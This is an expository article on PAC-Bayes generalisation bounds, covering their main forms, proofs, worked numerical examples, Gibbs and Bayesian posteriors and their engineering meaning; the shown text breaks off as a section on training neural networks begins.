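# PAC-Bayes bounds and what they mean in engineering use

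## What does a PAC-Bayes bound promise?

PAC-Bayes theory is a branch of statistical learning theory, which studies when a model fitted to one set of data will keep working on new data. Its main results are upper limits on the expected error of a model picked at random from a probability distribution over models, which a learning algorithm has fitted to training data. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", an older kind of guarantee. "Bayes" refers to Bayesian statistics, from which the theory takes some vocabulary but less substance than the name suggests. Researchers use the bounds to study why trained models generalise, to design training algorithms, and to certify classifiers and controllers.

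### Risk, and why training error understates it

A *hypothesis*, written h, is one candidate model, such as a classifier with fixed weights or a controller with fixed gains. A *loss* scores a hypothesis on one data point. In classification the usual loss is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one, while regression more often uses squared or absolute error. The basic theory needs a loss with a known upper bound, which rescaling can always make 1.

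The *risk* of a hypothesis, R(h), is its expected loss on a new data point. We can't compute it because it depends on the unknown distribution that produces the data, but we can compute the *empirical risk* r(h), the average loss of h on the n training points. To connect the two, the standard theory assumes that the data are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.): every point, old or new, comes from the same distribution, and no point influences another. Successive frames of one video are not independent. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) gives an example of data that are not identically distributed. People in high-altitude cities have lower blood oxygen than people at sea level, so a diagnostic model trained on one population and used on the other receives data from a different distribution. A standard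 bound covers the *operating distribution*, meaning the conditions that a deployed system meets, only if the training data came from that distribution too.

Suppose an engineer fixes one hypothesis before looking at any data. Then r(h) is an honest estimate of R(h), and a classical result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of the estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ r(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

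For 1,000 data points and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.039, but this assumes the hypothesis was chosen without using the data. Learning algorithms search many hypotheses and keep one that did well on the training data, so its training error tends to underestimate its risk. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this to choosing an archer for a competition by letting each candidate shoot once. If enough poor archers turn up, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be chosen. Similarly, if a thousand classifiers label ten points by independent coin flips, there is about a 62% chance that at least one gets all ten right, and that classifier will still be wrong half the time on new data. This is called *overfitting*, and a generalisation bound is a limit on risk that remains valid despite it.

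The simplest repair is to widen the margin to account for the number of candidates. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) does this for a set of M hypotheses by adding up their individual chances of a misleading result. This replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(M/δ), and the inequality then holds for all M at once, including whichever one the algorithm picks. The margin grows slowly with M, and at n = 1,000 it is 0.045 for three hypotheses and 0.092 for a million. But a network with a million 32-bit weights has 2 to the power 32 million possible settings, and the formula then gives a margin of about 105 on an error rate that cannot exceed 1. Such a bound is *vacuous*, meaning that it is true but carries no information. For hypotheses with real-valued parameters, M is infinite and the formula gives no bound.

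### Replacing the count with a distance

PAC-Bayes theory avoids counting hypotheses by using probability distributions over them. The *prior* P is a distribution that the user fixes without looking at the data used in the bound. The *posterior* Q is any distribution that the user or the algorithm chooses once those data are available. The *posterior-averaged risk* R(Q) is the expected risk of a hypothesis drawn from Q, and r(Q) is the average empirical risk under Q.

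The cost of learning is now the distance that Q has moved away from P. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler or *KL divergence*, which for a finite set of hypotheses is

KL(Q||P) = Σ Q(h) ln( Q(h) / P(h) ).

The KL divergence KL(Q‖P) is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise. It is infinite if Q gives positive probability to a hypothesis that has zero probability under P.

For example, suppose there are three classifiers. The prior gives each a weight of one third, and after training the posterior weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

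| Classifier | Risk R(h) | Prior weight | Posterior weight | Share of R(Q) | Share of KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.02 | 1/3 | 0.7 | 0.014 | 0.519 |
| B | 0.05 | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.010 | −0.102 |
| C | 0.20 | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.020 | −0.120 |
| Total | | 1 | 1 | 0.044 | 0.297 |

The posterior-averaged risk is 0.044, compared with 0.09 under the prior. No single classifier in the set has a risk of 0.044, and almost half of it comes from classifier C, which has only a tenth of the posterior weight.

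With continuous parameters, the KL divergence often has a geometric interpretation. For example, the prior over a controller's gains might be a Gaussian centred on zero with variance σ² in every direction, and the posterior a Gaussian of the same width centred on the trained gains m. Alquier's formula for two Gaussians then reduces to |m|²/2σ², which is half the squared distance that training moved the centre, measured in units of σ. The number of parameters does not appear in this expression, which is the reason to hope that the approach might work for very large models.

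### The bound itself

In words, the generic PAC-Bayes bound is this. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training sample, every posterior Q has a posterior-averaged risk no greater than its average empirical risk plus a penalty, and the penalty grows with KL(Q||P) and shrinks as n grows. One concrete form, for losses between 0 and 1, comes from McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*:

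R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √( (KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ) + ln n + 2) / (2n − 1) ).

Other forms of the bound combine the same ingredients into a different penalty, and some are much tighter. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) describes the strategy as taking a reference predictor's ability to generalise and extending it to all other predictors, with an added penalty. The reference predictor is itself random and is usually chosen without the data. If the algorithm learns nothing and returns Q = P, the KL divergence is zero, but McAllester's penalty is not. With 1,000 points and δ = 0.05 it is still 0.077, about twice the 0.039 margin for a single fixed hypothesis, because of the extra ln n + 2 under the root.

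Everything on the right-hand side can be computed, so this is an *empirical* bound in Alquier's terms. An *oracle* bound instead compares a method with the best risk achievable in the set. A theorist can use it to judge how good the method is, but it contains unknown quantities, so it can't provide a number for a certificate.

For the three classifiers, suppose the average empirical risk on 1,000 points is also 0.044 and δ = 0.05. The penalty is then 0.078 and the bound is 0.122. With 10,000 points, the bound would be 0.071. Both bounds are correct but loose.

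Because the bound holds for every posterior at once, the user can look at the data, try many choices of Q, and keep the one with the lowest bound, without increasing the allowance δ. In the example, if classifier A's empirical risk is 0.02, the user gets a lower bound by putting all the weight on A than by using the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The KL divergence rises to ln 3, about 1.10, and the penalty rises to 0.081, but the bound drops to 0.101.

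With three candidates there is no good reason to spread the posterior across them. McAllester points out that spreading it helps when exponentially many models fit the data about equally well, since a posterior that covers them all stays much closer to the prior than one concentrated on a single model. With continuous parameters the user has to spread it. A prior with a smooth density gives probability zero to any exact parameter setting, so a posterior concentrated on one setting has infinite KL divergence from the prior and the bound is vacuous. Handling continuous models therefore requires the average in R(Q), which makes the average hard to drop when somebody objects to it.

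### Three layers of chance

Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) write in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* that how we interpret a probabilistic guarantee depends on what it treats as random: the training data, the model's parameters or the future observations. A PAC-Bayes bound involves all three but treats them differently.

The *confidence parameter* δ concerns only the randomness in collecting the training sample. It is the allowed probability that the sample is so unrepresentative that the bound fails. If a hundred teams each collected their own 1,000 points and computed the bound with δ = 0.05, we should expect at most about five of them to get a false bound, and those teams could not tell from the bound itself that it was false. So δ = 0.05 does not mean that 95% of the models under Q are good, or that the system works 95% of the time.

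The draw of a hypothesis from Q and the draw of a new data point are two further sources of randomness, and the bound averages over both. An engineer who drew a new classifier from the example's posterior for each of 1,000 new inputs would expect 44 errors in total, but one who used a single drawn classifier throughout might expect 20, 50 or 200, depending on which classifier was drawn.

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues order generalisation guarantees from least to most specific. A guarantee in expectation averages over both training samples and hypotheses, so it describes a learning method across many hypothetical datasets. A standard PAC-Bayes guarantee holds with high probability for the sample actually observed, but still averages over hypotheses. A single-draw guarantee, also known as a *disintegrated bound*, holds with high probability for the observed sample and the one hypothesis drawn.

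### What the words "prior" and "posterior" do not mean

A PAC-Bayes bound holds even if the prior is wrong, because McAllester's theorem assumes no relation between the prior P and the distribution of the data. In Bayesian statistics, by contrast, a prior expresses what someone believes before seeing the data, Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior, and the conclusions deserve about as much trust as the prior and the model behind them.

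Suppose the user had given classifier C, the worst of the three, a prior weight of 0.98, with 0.01 each for A and B. For the same posterior, the KL divergence rises from 0.30 to 3.34 and the bound at n = 1,000 rises from 0.122 to 0.131. A bad prior increases the penalty and loosens the bound, sometimes until it is useless, but the bound stays valid.

The posterior can be chosen just as freely. Dekel and Dvijotham (2011) give the order of events in their lecture notes, *PAC-Bayes Analysis*: choose P, observe the data, choose Q, output Q. They add that Q "need not be a Bayesian posterior, it can be any distribution". According to Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, the Bayesian names come from a resemblance that McAllester noticed, since one distribution precedes the data and the other follows them, and the names have caused confusion ever since. The prior can exist only in the analysis, without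 the learning algorithm ever using it.

*Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) states that the prior P must be independent of the sample on which the user evaluates the empirical risk. Otherwise, the user could set P equal to Q after seeing those data, make the KL divergence zero, and certify a model that had merely memorised its training set. The user can still choose a *data-dependent prior* by splitting the data, training the prior on one part, and computing the bound on the other, with n counting only the points in that second part. Several experimental studies have found that this gives much tighter bounds.

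### Where the theory came from

The "PAC" half comes from Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), which studies what a machine can provably learn from examples in a feasible amount of time. Valiant required the machine to produce, with high probability, a program that is almost always right, whatever distribution the examples come from. It did not have to find the exact rule. He illustrated the two tolerances with an urn of marbles. If the urn holds ten types, by his formula about 2,900 random draws are enough to be 99% sure that the types already seen make up at least 99% of the urn, however the types are mixed. The 99% certainty is the "probably" and the 99% coverage is the "approximately". PAC-Bayes bounds keep this structure, with δ as the first tolerance and the limit on R(Q) in place of the second, but they drop the requirement that learning take a feasible amount of computing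 time.

In the 1990s several researchers wanted the same kind of guarantee for methods that use prior knowledge. Shawe-Taylor and Williamson (1997), in *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator*, studied the question for a Bayesian method. McAllester (1998), in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, extended the counting argument to a countable list of hypotheses with unequal weights. The bound for each hypothesis includes the term ln(1/P(h)), so it is tighter for hypotheses to which the user gave a higher prior probability. The same paper covered a model drawn at random from a chosen subset of hypotheses, but the weights within the subset still had to follow the prior. McAllester (1999), in *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging*, removed that restriction and allowed any posterior. The 2003 paper simplified the proof and stated the bound in the form shown above.

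R(Q), the quantity on the left of the inequality, is the error rate of a procedure McAllester called stochastic model selection, in which the system draws a model from Q and predicts with it. He expected a weighted vote of all the models to do better, and left proving a better guarantee for it as an open problem.

Engineers usually train a perception network or a controller, fix its weights, test it and ship that one model in every unit. They judge it by missed obstacles, stopping distances or hours between failures, and a loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1 may track those quantities well or badly. Even a correct PAC-Bayes bound on R(Q), which is an average over models drawn from Q, may not describe any device they will build or anything they can measure.

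## Why is the bound true, and how do its main forms differ?

The proof of a PAC-Bayes bound starts with an average over hypotheses drawn from Q. The learning algorithm chooses Q after seeing the data, so Q may favour hypotheses whose training error is misleadingly low. The prior P cannot do this, because the user fixed it beforehand. The proof therefore replaces the average over Q with an average over P, which adds the KL divergence between Q and P to the bound. Standard statistical arguments then bound the average over P. *Generalization Bounds* (Hellström, Durisi and colleagues, 2025) shows that many proofs in the field share this modular structure, so a reader who has followed one can follow most of the others.

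### From the posterior to the prior

Let φ be any function that gives each hypothesis a number. Write E_Q[φ] for the average of φ(h) when h comes from Q, and E_P for the same average under P. Then for every posterior Q,

E_Q[φ] ≤ KL(Q||P) + ln E_P[exp φ].

This is the *change-of-measure inequality*. Alquier traces it to Kullback for finite sets and to Donsker and Varadhan in general. The finite case has a short proof. Multiplying and dividing by Q(h) gives

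E_P[exp φ] ≥ E_Q[ exp( φ(h) − ln(Q(h)/P(h)) ) ],

where the two sides differ only if P gives weight to hypotheses that Q leaves out. The logarithm is a concave function, so the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (this is Jensen's inequality). Taking logarithms of both sides therefore gives ln E_P[exp φ] ≥ E_Q[φ] − KL(Q||P), which is the inequality with its terms rearranged.

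An extreme case shows why the inequality uses an exponential. Suppose there are 1,000 hypotheses with equal prior weight, and φ is 10 for one of them and 0 for the rest. The plain average of φ under P is 0.01, which barely reflects the outlier. Now let Q put all its weight on the outlier, so E_Q[φ] = 10. The KL divergence is ln 1,000, or 6.91, and ln E_P[exp φ] is 3.14, so the inequality is 10 ≤ 10.05. The exponential makes the outlier large enough to affect the prior average noticeably, and the KL term covers the rest. In general, the two sides are equal when Q is proportional to P × exp φ. With φ = −λr(h), that distribution is the Gibbs posterior, a common target for learning algorithms.

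### Limiting the exponential moment

To get a generalisation bound, we choose a φ that measures how badly the sample misrepresents h. The choice that leads to the tightest standard form is φ(h) = n × kl(r(h)||R(h)), where the small kl compares two error rates:

kl(q||p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The quantity kl(q||p) is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability q and one with probability p. It is zero when q = p and grows as q and p move further apart. For example, kl(0.05||0.077) is about 0.0058.

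With this φ, the last term of the change-of-measure inequality contains the *exponential moment*

X = E_P[ exp( n × kl(r(h)||R(h)) ) ].

X is a random number that depends on the sample and the prior P, but not on Q. We need its expected value over all possible samples. Because P does not depend on the sample, we can swap the two averages, averaging first over samples for a fixed h and then over h. For a fixed h, the losses are n independent values between 0 and 1 with mean R(h). Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, proves that the expected value is at most 2√n when n is at least 8.

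His argument has two parts. He first replaces each loss by a coin flip, worth 0 or 1, with the same mean. Since the exponential of the kl is a convex function of the losses, this replacement can only raise the expected value. For coin flips he then writes out the sum over the possible numbers of errors k, and the unknown risk cancels, leaving

Σ (n choose k) (k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^(n−k).

The limit depends only on n, so it holds for every hypothesis and every data distribution. For n = 10,000, Maurer's more exact formula gives a limit of about 127 on the sum, while the simpler 2√n gives 200.

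### Back to an inequality about averages

Markov's inequality states that a nonnegative random number exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, X is no greater than 2√n/δ. Putting this into the change-of-measure inequality gives, for every Q,

E_Q[ n × kl(r(h)||R(h)) ] ≤ KL(Q||P) + ln(2√n/δ).

The kl is also convex, so the kl between two averages is at most the average of the kl's. Dividing by n then gives

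kl(r(Q)||R(Q)) ≤ [ KL(Q||P) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n.

This is the *Seeger–Maurer bound*. Langford and Seeger proved the first version in 2001. Maurer improved a version that had ln(2n) in place of ln(2√n), and n − 1 in place of n. He calls his gain "not spectacular", but for n = 10,000 it lowers the failure probability of the same limit from 1/100 to below 1/10,000.

According to Maurer, Markov's inequality is the loosest step. The convexity step can also lose information that matters to an engineer, because the finished bound contains only averages over the posterior, and errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a posterior is split evenly between a hypothesis with training error 0.05 and risk 0.15, and another with training error 0.15 and risk 0.05. Each training error differs from the risk by 0.10, yet r(Q) and R(Q) are both 0.10 and the kl between them is zero.

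### Where each assumption enters

Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, point out that the change of measure, Markov's inequality and the convexity step need none of the usual assumptions about priors, data or losses. Those assumptions are used only to limit the exponential moment. Dropping one requires another way to limit that moment, but the rest of the proof does not change.

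If the prior P depends on the sample, we can't swap the averages, and X can be enormous. For example, somebody could look at 10,000 training points and then put the whole prior on a lookup table that is right on those points and wrong on half of all others. The table's training error is 0 and its risk is 0.5. Since kl(0||0.5) = ln 2, X is 2^10,000 for every sample, whereas the proof requires the average of X to be at most 200.

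The prior can depend on the data if the dependence is mild. One way to measure this dependence is *differential privacy*. A rule for choosing the prior is ε-differentially private if changing any one data point changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most exp(ε). Dziugaite and Roy showed in 2018 that such a prior can be chosen using all the data if extra terms are added to the bound. These terms grow quickly with ε. By the formula that Rivasplata and colleagues give, with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the numerator grows by about 2.7 if ε = 0.01 and by about 66 if ε = 0.1.

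When we fix h and average over samples, we assume that the data points are independent and all come from one distribution. If the 10,000 points were instead copies of a single point, a classifier with risk 0.5 would have a training error of either 0 or 1, and X would again be 2 to the power 10,000. Real measurements fall between copies and independent draws, and bounds for dependent data, which matter in robotics, need a different limit on X.

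Maurer could replace losses with coin flips because the loss is bounded. An unbounded loss could be tiny on nearly every input and huge on a few that the sample missed, and the exponential moment might be infinite. For such losses, *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) starts from a form of the bound that keeps the exponential moment as a separate term, which a further assumption must then limit.

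### Why one bound covers every posterior

The proof uses probability only once, when Markov's inequality limits X. Since X does not involve Q, there is one bad event, which depends only on the sample and the prior and has probability at most δ. If it does not happen, the change-of-measure inequality holds with certainty for all posteriors, because it is a fact about averages and does not depend on sampling. The user can therefore try any number of posteriors in search of the lowest limit without increasing δ. In the counting argument for M hypotheses, by contrast, each hypothesis has its own bad event, and the probabilities add up.

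The freedom to search does not extend to anything inside X, including the prior, because a different prior gives a different X with its own bad event. An engineer who computes the bound with 20 priors and reports the best result should use δ/20 in each computation, which adds ln 20, about 3, to the numerator. This increase is relatively small when the numerator is already large, but without the correction the reported bound is no longer guaranteed at level δ.

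### Two simpler forms

The Seeger–Maurer bound limits R(Q) indirectly, so the user has to find the largest p for which kl(r(Q)||p) is at most the right-hand side. No simple formula gives this p, but a computer can find it in a few steps of bisection. Replacing this step with an explicit formula makes the bound somewhat looser.

Pinsker's inequality, kl(q||p) ≥ 2(p − q)², leads from the Seeger–Maurer bound to McAllester's square-root form:

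R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √( [ KL(Q||P) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / 2n ).

It has slightly better constants than the version McAllester published in 2003.

Catoni's linear form comes from a different φ. Fix a positive number λ before seeing the data, and let φ(h) = λ(R(h) − r(h)). Hoeffding's lemma, the result behind Hoeffding's inequality, limits the expected value of exp φ to exp(λ²/8n) for each fixed h. Change of measure and Markov's inequality then work as before, and the convexity step is unnecessary because φ is already linear in the two risks. Dividing by λ gives

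R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + [ KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ) ]/λ + λ/(8n).

Catoni's linear form has no ln(2√n) term, but it requires choosing λ. A small λ makes the middle term large, and a large λ makes the last term large. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at λ = √(8n[KL + ln(1/δ)]), where it is √([KL + ln(1/δ)]/(2n)). With this λ, the bound is McAllester's form without the ln(2√n).

Rivasplata and colleagues fit all of these into one template. Earlier researchers had done the same for priors fixed without the data. The user picks a convex function that compares R with r, limits its exponential moment under the prior, and derives a bound.

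### One case through all three

Take n = 10,000 data points, an average training error r(Q) of 0.05, a KL divergence of 50 and δ = 0.05. Then ln(2√n/δ) is 8.29, and the right-hand side of the Seeger–Maurer bound is 58.29/10,000, or 0.00583. The largest p with kl(0.05||p) ≤ 0.00583 is about 0.077. McAllester's form gives 0.05 + √(0.00583/2), about 0.104. For Catoni's form, KL + ln(1/δ) is 53.0, the best λ is about 2,060, and the bound is 0.101.

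These three calculations use the same data, posterior and prior. The allowance above the training error is 0.027 in the first and about 0.05 in the other two. In the next table, only the training error changes.

| Training error r(Q) | Seeger–Maurer | McAllester | Catoni, linear, best λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.006 | 0.054 | 0.051 |
| 0.05 | 0.077 | 0.104 | 0.101 |
| 0.50 | 0.554 | 0.554 | 0.551 |

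At a training error of one half, Catoni's form is slightly better than the other two because it lacks the ln(2√n) term. At zero training error, the Seeger–Maurer limit is about a ninth of the others.

The kl form is tighter at low error rates because rare errors have a small variance. For a classifier with error rate p, the 0-1 error on one example has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0475 at p = 0.05. An observed error rate near 0.05 is therefore a much more precise estimate than one near 0.5. When q and p are close, kl(q||p) is roughly (p − q)² / (2p(1 − p)), which takes the variance into account. Pinsker's inequality replaces p(1 − p) with its largest value, 1/4. Hoeffding's lemma uses the same worst-case variance, so the margins in McAllester's and Catoni's bounds do not shrink when the training error does.

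A sharper version of Pinsker's inequality, kl(q||p) ≥ (p − q)²/(2p) for q < p, keeps most of the benefit in an explicit formula. Writing B for the right-hand side of the Seeger–Maurer bound, *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (2025) states the result as

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √( 2 r(Q) B ) + 2B.

In the running case, the formula gives 0.086. As n grows, B shrinks roughly as 1/n if the KL divergence stays the same. When r(Q) is well above zero, the square root dominates, and halving the margin takes about four times as much data. When r(Q) is zero, only 2B remains, and twice as much data is enough. Alquier stresses this faster rate for neural networks, which can usually fit their training data perfectly. However, the KL divergence often grows with n, which slows both rates.

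### Choosing λ without cheating

In the running case, the best λ for Catoni's linear form was 2,060, but that value depends on the data through Q and the KL divergence. Because λ is inside the exponential moment, each value of λ has its own bad event. Choosing the best λ after seeing the data and reporting 0.101 as a 95% guarantee is therefore an error, even though the number looks reasonable.

The simplest remedy is to guess the KL divergence and fix λ in advance. An engineer who expects a divergence of about 50, based on earlier projects, can set λ = 2,060, and the bound is valid however wrong the guess is. If λ is wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the margin grows by 25%, which raises the limit in the running case from 0.101 to 0.114. A λ of 100 would raise it to 0.58.

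Alquier instead fixes a finite list of candidate values of λ in advance, divides δ equally among them, and uses whichever value gives the lowest limit. With K values, this replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(K/δ). The limit is 0.103 with the 14 powers of two from 1 to 8,192, and 0.106 with every whole number from 1 to 10,000. The shorter list gives the lower limit because a value of λ near the best one is almost as good, so the extra values in the longer list increase K but barely improve the choice of λ.

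Tuning λ is not a problem when the prior is uniform over M hypotheses and Q puts all its weight on one of them. The KL divergence is then always ln M, so the user can compute the best λ, √(8n ln(M/δ)), before seeing any data. With this λ, Catoni's form is exactly the counting bound for M hypotheses, with margin √(ln(M/δ)/2n).

Thiemann, Igel and colleagues published a bound in 2017 that has a parameter λ of another kind:

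R(Q) ≤ r(Q)/(1 − λ/2) + [ KL(Q||P) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / ( nλ(1 − λ/2) ), for λ between 0 and 2.

The bound with λ follows from the Seeger–Maurer bound by simple algebra, with no further use of probability, so the user can tune λ on the data without correcting the bound. In the running case, the best λ is about 0.38 and gives a bound of 0.081. That is slightly worse than the Seeger–Maurer limit of 0.077, but a formula like this is much easier for an optimisation program to minimise.

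### How much a better inequality could still gain

Catoni also found a non-linear bound, which appears in his monograph *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007). With a parameter β fixed in advance, it is

R(Q) ≤ [ 1 − exp( −β r(Q) − [KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ)]/n ) ] / (1 − exp(−β)).

With β = 1, it gives 0.085 in the running case, well below the linear form's value. With the best β, about 0.44, it gives 0.0757, exactly what the Seeger–Maurer bound would give without the ln(2√n) term. The best β depends on the data, so the same warning applies.

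Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) proved in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* that, for a given training error and KL divergence, no convex comparison function in the general template can produce a lower limit than Catoni's bound at its best β. In this example, that limit is 0.0757 and the Seeger–Maurer limit is 0.0771, so a better comparison function could lower the latter by at most about 0.0014. Their paper left open whether a valid bound can always drop the ln(2√n) term. Maurer had shown that the exponential moment is at least √n for 0/1 losses, so removing the term would take a different kind of proof from his.

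Other refinements help in particular circumstances:

- Bernstein-type bounds, such as one by Tolstikhin and Seldin from 2013, use the measured variance of the loss. They help when losses lie strictly between 0 and 1 and vary little. A controller whose loss is always between 0.4 and 0.6 is an example, since replacing its losses by coin flips exaggerates their variance. For 0/1 errors the average already determines the variance, so there is much less to gain.
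- Guan, Farokhi and Zhu (2025), in *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds*, use other divergences in place of the KL divergence, and remove the ln(2√n) when the set of hypotheses is finite and the prior uniform. In their test problem, with 50 hypotheses and δ = 0.025, this lowers the limit on the kl from 0.106 to 0.076 at n = 100. But the result is the classical bound for a single chosen hypothesis, so it does not help with a posterior spread over a continuous set.
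- *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (2026) also changes the divergence, and obtains tighter PAC-Bayes bounds for losses that have no upper limit but whose extreme values are no more common than a Gaussian's.

In the running case, the KL divergence contributes 50 of the 58.3 in the numerator. The Seeger–Maurer limit would be 0.062 if the KL divergence were 5, 0.150 if it were 500, and 0.50 if it were 5,000. Reducing the KL divergence or the training error lowers the limit far more than any further work on the inequality could.

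However, the proof does not ensure that the KL divergence will be small. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue that a built-in preference among hypotheses prevents overfitting only if it suits the problem. They consider a learner with no preference, which starts from a uniform distribution over all labellings of the inputs. To apply the Seeger–Maurer bound to this learner, suppose there are two labels and 10,000 different training inputs, and the posterior is uniform over all the labellings that fit them. The training error is zero, but each training point rules out half of the remaining labellings, so the KL divergence is 10,000 × ln 2, or 6,931. The upper bound on the risk is then 0.5004, which is no better than guessing, the most this learner can do on inputs it has not seen.

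## How does a bound become a learning algorithm?

A PAC-Bayes bound holds for every posterior at once, so an algorithm can search for the posterior with the lowest bound and report that minimum as its certificate. For Catoni's linear bound, a short calculation gives the best posterior exactly. For neural networks, the exact answer is too hard to compute, so practitioners use gradient descent to find a good posterior among Gaussians.

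### The Gibbs posterior

Fix λ before seeing the data. The only part of Catoni's linear bound that depends on Q is then r(Q) + KL(Q||P)/λ. The change-of-measure inequality with φ(h) = −λr(h) limits how small this sum can be:

r(Q) + KL(Q||P)/λ ≥ −(1/λ) ln E_P[exp(−λr)].

The right-hand side does not depend on Q, and the two sides are equal only when Q is the Gibbs posterior, so the Gibbs posterior minimises the bound.

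The inverse temperature λ sets how heavily training error counts relative to KL divergence. Lowering the average training error by 0.01 justifies up to 0.01λ of extra divergence. At λ = 0 the Gibbs posterior equals the prior, and as λ grows it concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest training error.

*How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* works through a case with 500 data points and two predictors. One predictor makes no errors on the data and the other is wrong half the time. The prior gives each a weight of one half, δ is 0.05 and λ is 100. (The paper uses the symbol λ for the reciprocal, so the value printed there is 0.01.) The Gibbs posterior multiplies the weight of the bad predictor by exp(−50), or about 2 × 10^−22, so practically all the weight goes to the good one. The KL divergence is then ln 2, and the bound is

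0 + (0.693 + 2.996)/100 + 100/4,000 = 0.062.

The average training error under the prior is 0.25, so no test of the prior could have given a guarantee this low. The paper also considers a prior that puts all its weight on a third predictor, with a training error of 0.1. The posterior must then put all its weight on that predictor too, and the bound is 0.155. The first prior gives a better bound despite its higher average error because half of its weight is on an excellent predictor.

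The good predictor would need much less than half of the prior weight. If it had a millionth, and the rest were on predictors that are wrong half the time, the KL divergence would be 13.8 and the bound 0.193. But if it had only 10^−30 of the weight, moving to it would add 69 to the KL divergence, and at λ = 100 an improvement of 0.5 in training error offsets only 50. The Gibbs posterior would stay on the bad predictors, with a bound of 0.555. The paper proves that for most PAC-Bayes bounds in the literature, the best achievable certificate depends only on how the prior spreads its weight over different levels of training error, regardless of which predictors have those errors or how they are related.

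The choice of λ matters too. In the two-predictor case, the bound is 0.371 at λ = 10 and 0.254 at λ = 1,000. Alquier points out that a bad λ does more harm here than in a method that keeps the hypothesis with the lowest training error. In that method, λ appears only in the analysis, so a bad value loosens the bound but does not change the predictor. The Gibbs posterior depends on λ, so a bad value can also make the predictions worse. Alquier adds that when the bound is loose, the λ that minimises it will probably not perform well in practice.

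### When Bayes' rule minimises the bound

The *log-loss* is a common way to score models that output a probability for each possible label. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label that occurred. *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (Germain, Bach and colleagues, 2016) shows that, for this loss, the Gibbs posterior with λ = n is the ordinary Bayesian posterior.

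When r(h) is the average log-loss, exp(−n × r(h)) is the product of the probabilities that the model gave to the n observed labels, which statisticians call the likelihood. For example, if a model gave a probability of 0.9 to each of ten observed labels, its average log-loss is 0.105, and exp(−10 × 0.105) is 0.35, which is 0.9 to the power 10. The Gibbs formula therefore multiplies the prior by the likelihood, as Bayes' rule does.

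With this posterior, the minimum of n × r(Q) + KL(Q||P) is −ln Z, where Z is the marginal likelihood, the average likelihood under the prior. Bayesian statisticians use Z to choose between models because it tends to penalise needless complexity. Germain and colleagues conclude that choosing the model with the highest marginal likelihood amounts to choosing the one with the lowest PAC-Bayes bound. This justifies the practice without assuming that the prior is right, though it assumes i.i.d. data.

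The basic result needs a bounded loss, but log-loss has no upper limit because a model can give a probability near zero to something that then happens. Germain and colleagues first handle this by giving zero prior weight to any parameters whose log-loss can leave a fixed range, then extend the result to some unbounded losses by assuming that large values are rare enough. They also note a drawback of setting λ = n in the linear bound, which is that the last term, λ/(8n) for a loss between 0 and 1, stays at 1/8 however much data there is. Setting λ = √n makes that term shrink to zero as n grows, but the resulting posterior gives the data less influence than Bayes' rule does.

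A more serious problem arises when the model is *misspecified*, meaning that no available hypothesis matches the process that produced the data. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two models give heads a probability of 0.9 and 0.1. After 1,000 flips with 510 heads, the first model's likelihood is 9^20 (about 10^19) times the second's. With equal prior weights, Bayes' rule puts almost all the weight on the first model and predicts heads with a probability of 0.9. An equal mixture of the two would predict 0.5, which is correct. Its expected log-loss is 0.69, compared with 1.20 for either model alone.

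R(Q) is the average of the individual models' losses, which in this example is 1.20 for every Q, so the PAC-Bayes bound does not favour the mixture. Bayesian prediction instead averages the models' probabilities and then computes a single loss from the result. *Learning under Model Misspecification* (Masegosa, 2019) proves that a posterior that minimises the average loss also minimises the loss of the averaged prediction only if no mixture beats the best single model. This condition holds when one of the models is exactly right. When none is, the Bayesian posterior still tends to concentrate on the best single model as data accumulate, even if a mixture would predict better.

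Masegosa derives a tighter bound on the log-loss of the averaged prediction by subtracting a term that grows as the models disagree more. In the coin example, minimising this bound puts about 56% of the weight on the first model and predicts heads with a probability of about 0.54. The bound can't provide a numerical certificate because it contains a quantity that depends on the unknown data distribution. But that quantity doesn't change with Q, so an algorithm can still minimise the rest. A similar gap between the average model and the combined prediction arises for majority votes.

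### Training a neural network on its own bound

The normalising constant of a neural network's Gibbs posterior is an average over every possible setting of the weights, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network. The usual remedy is to restrict Q to a simple family of distributions and find the member with the lowest bound. Statisticians call the result a variational approximation of the Gibbs posterior.

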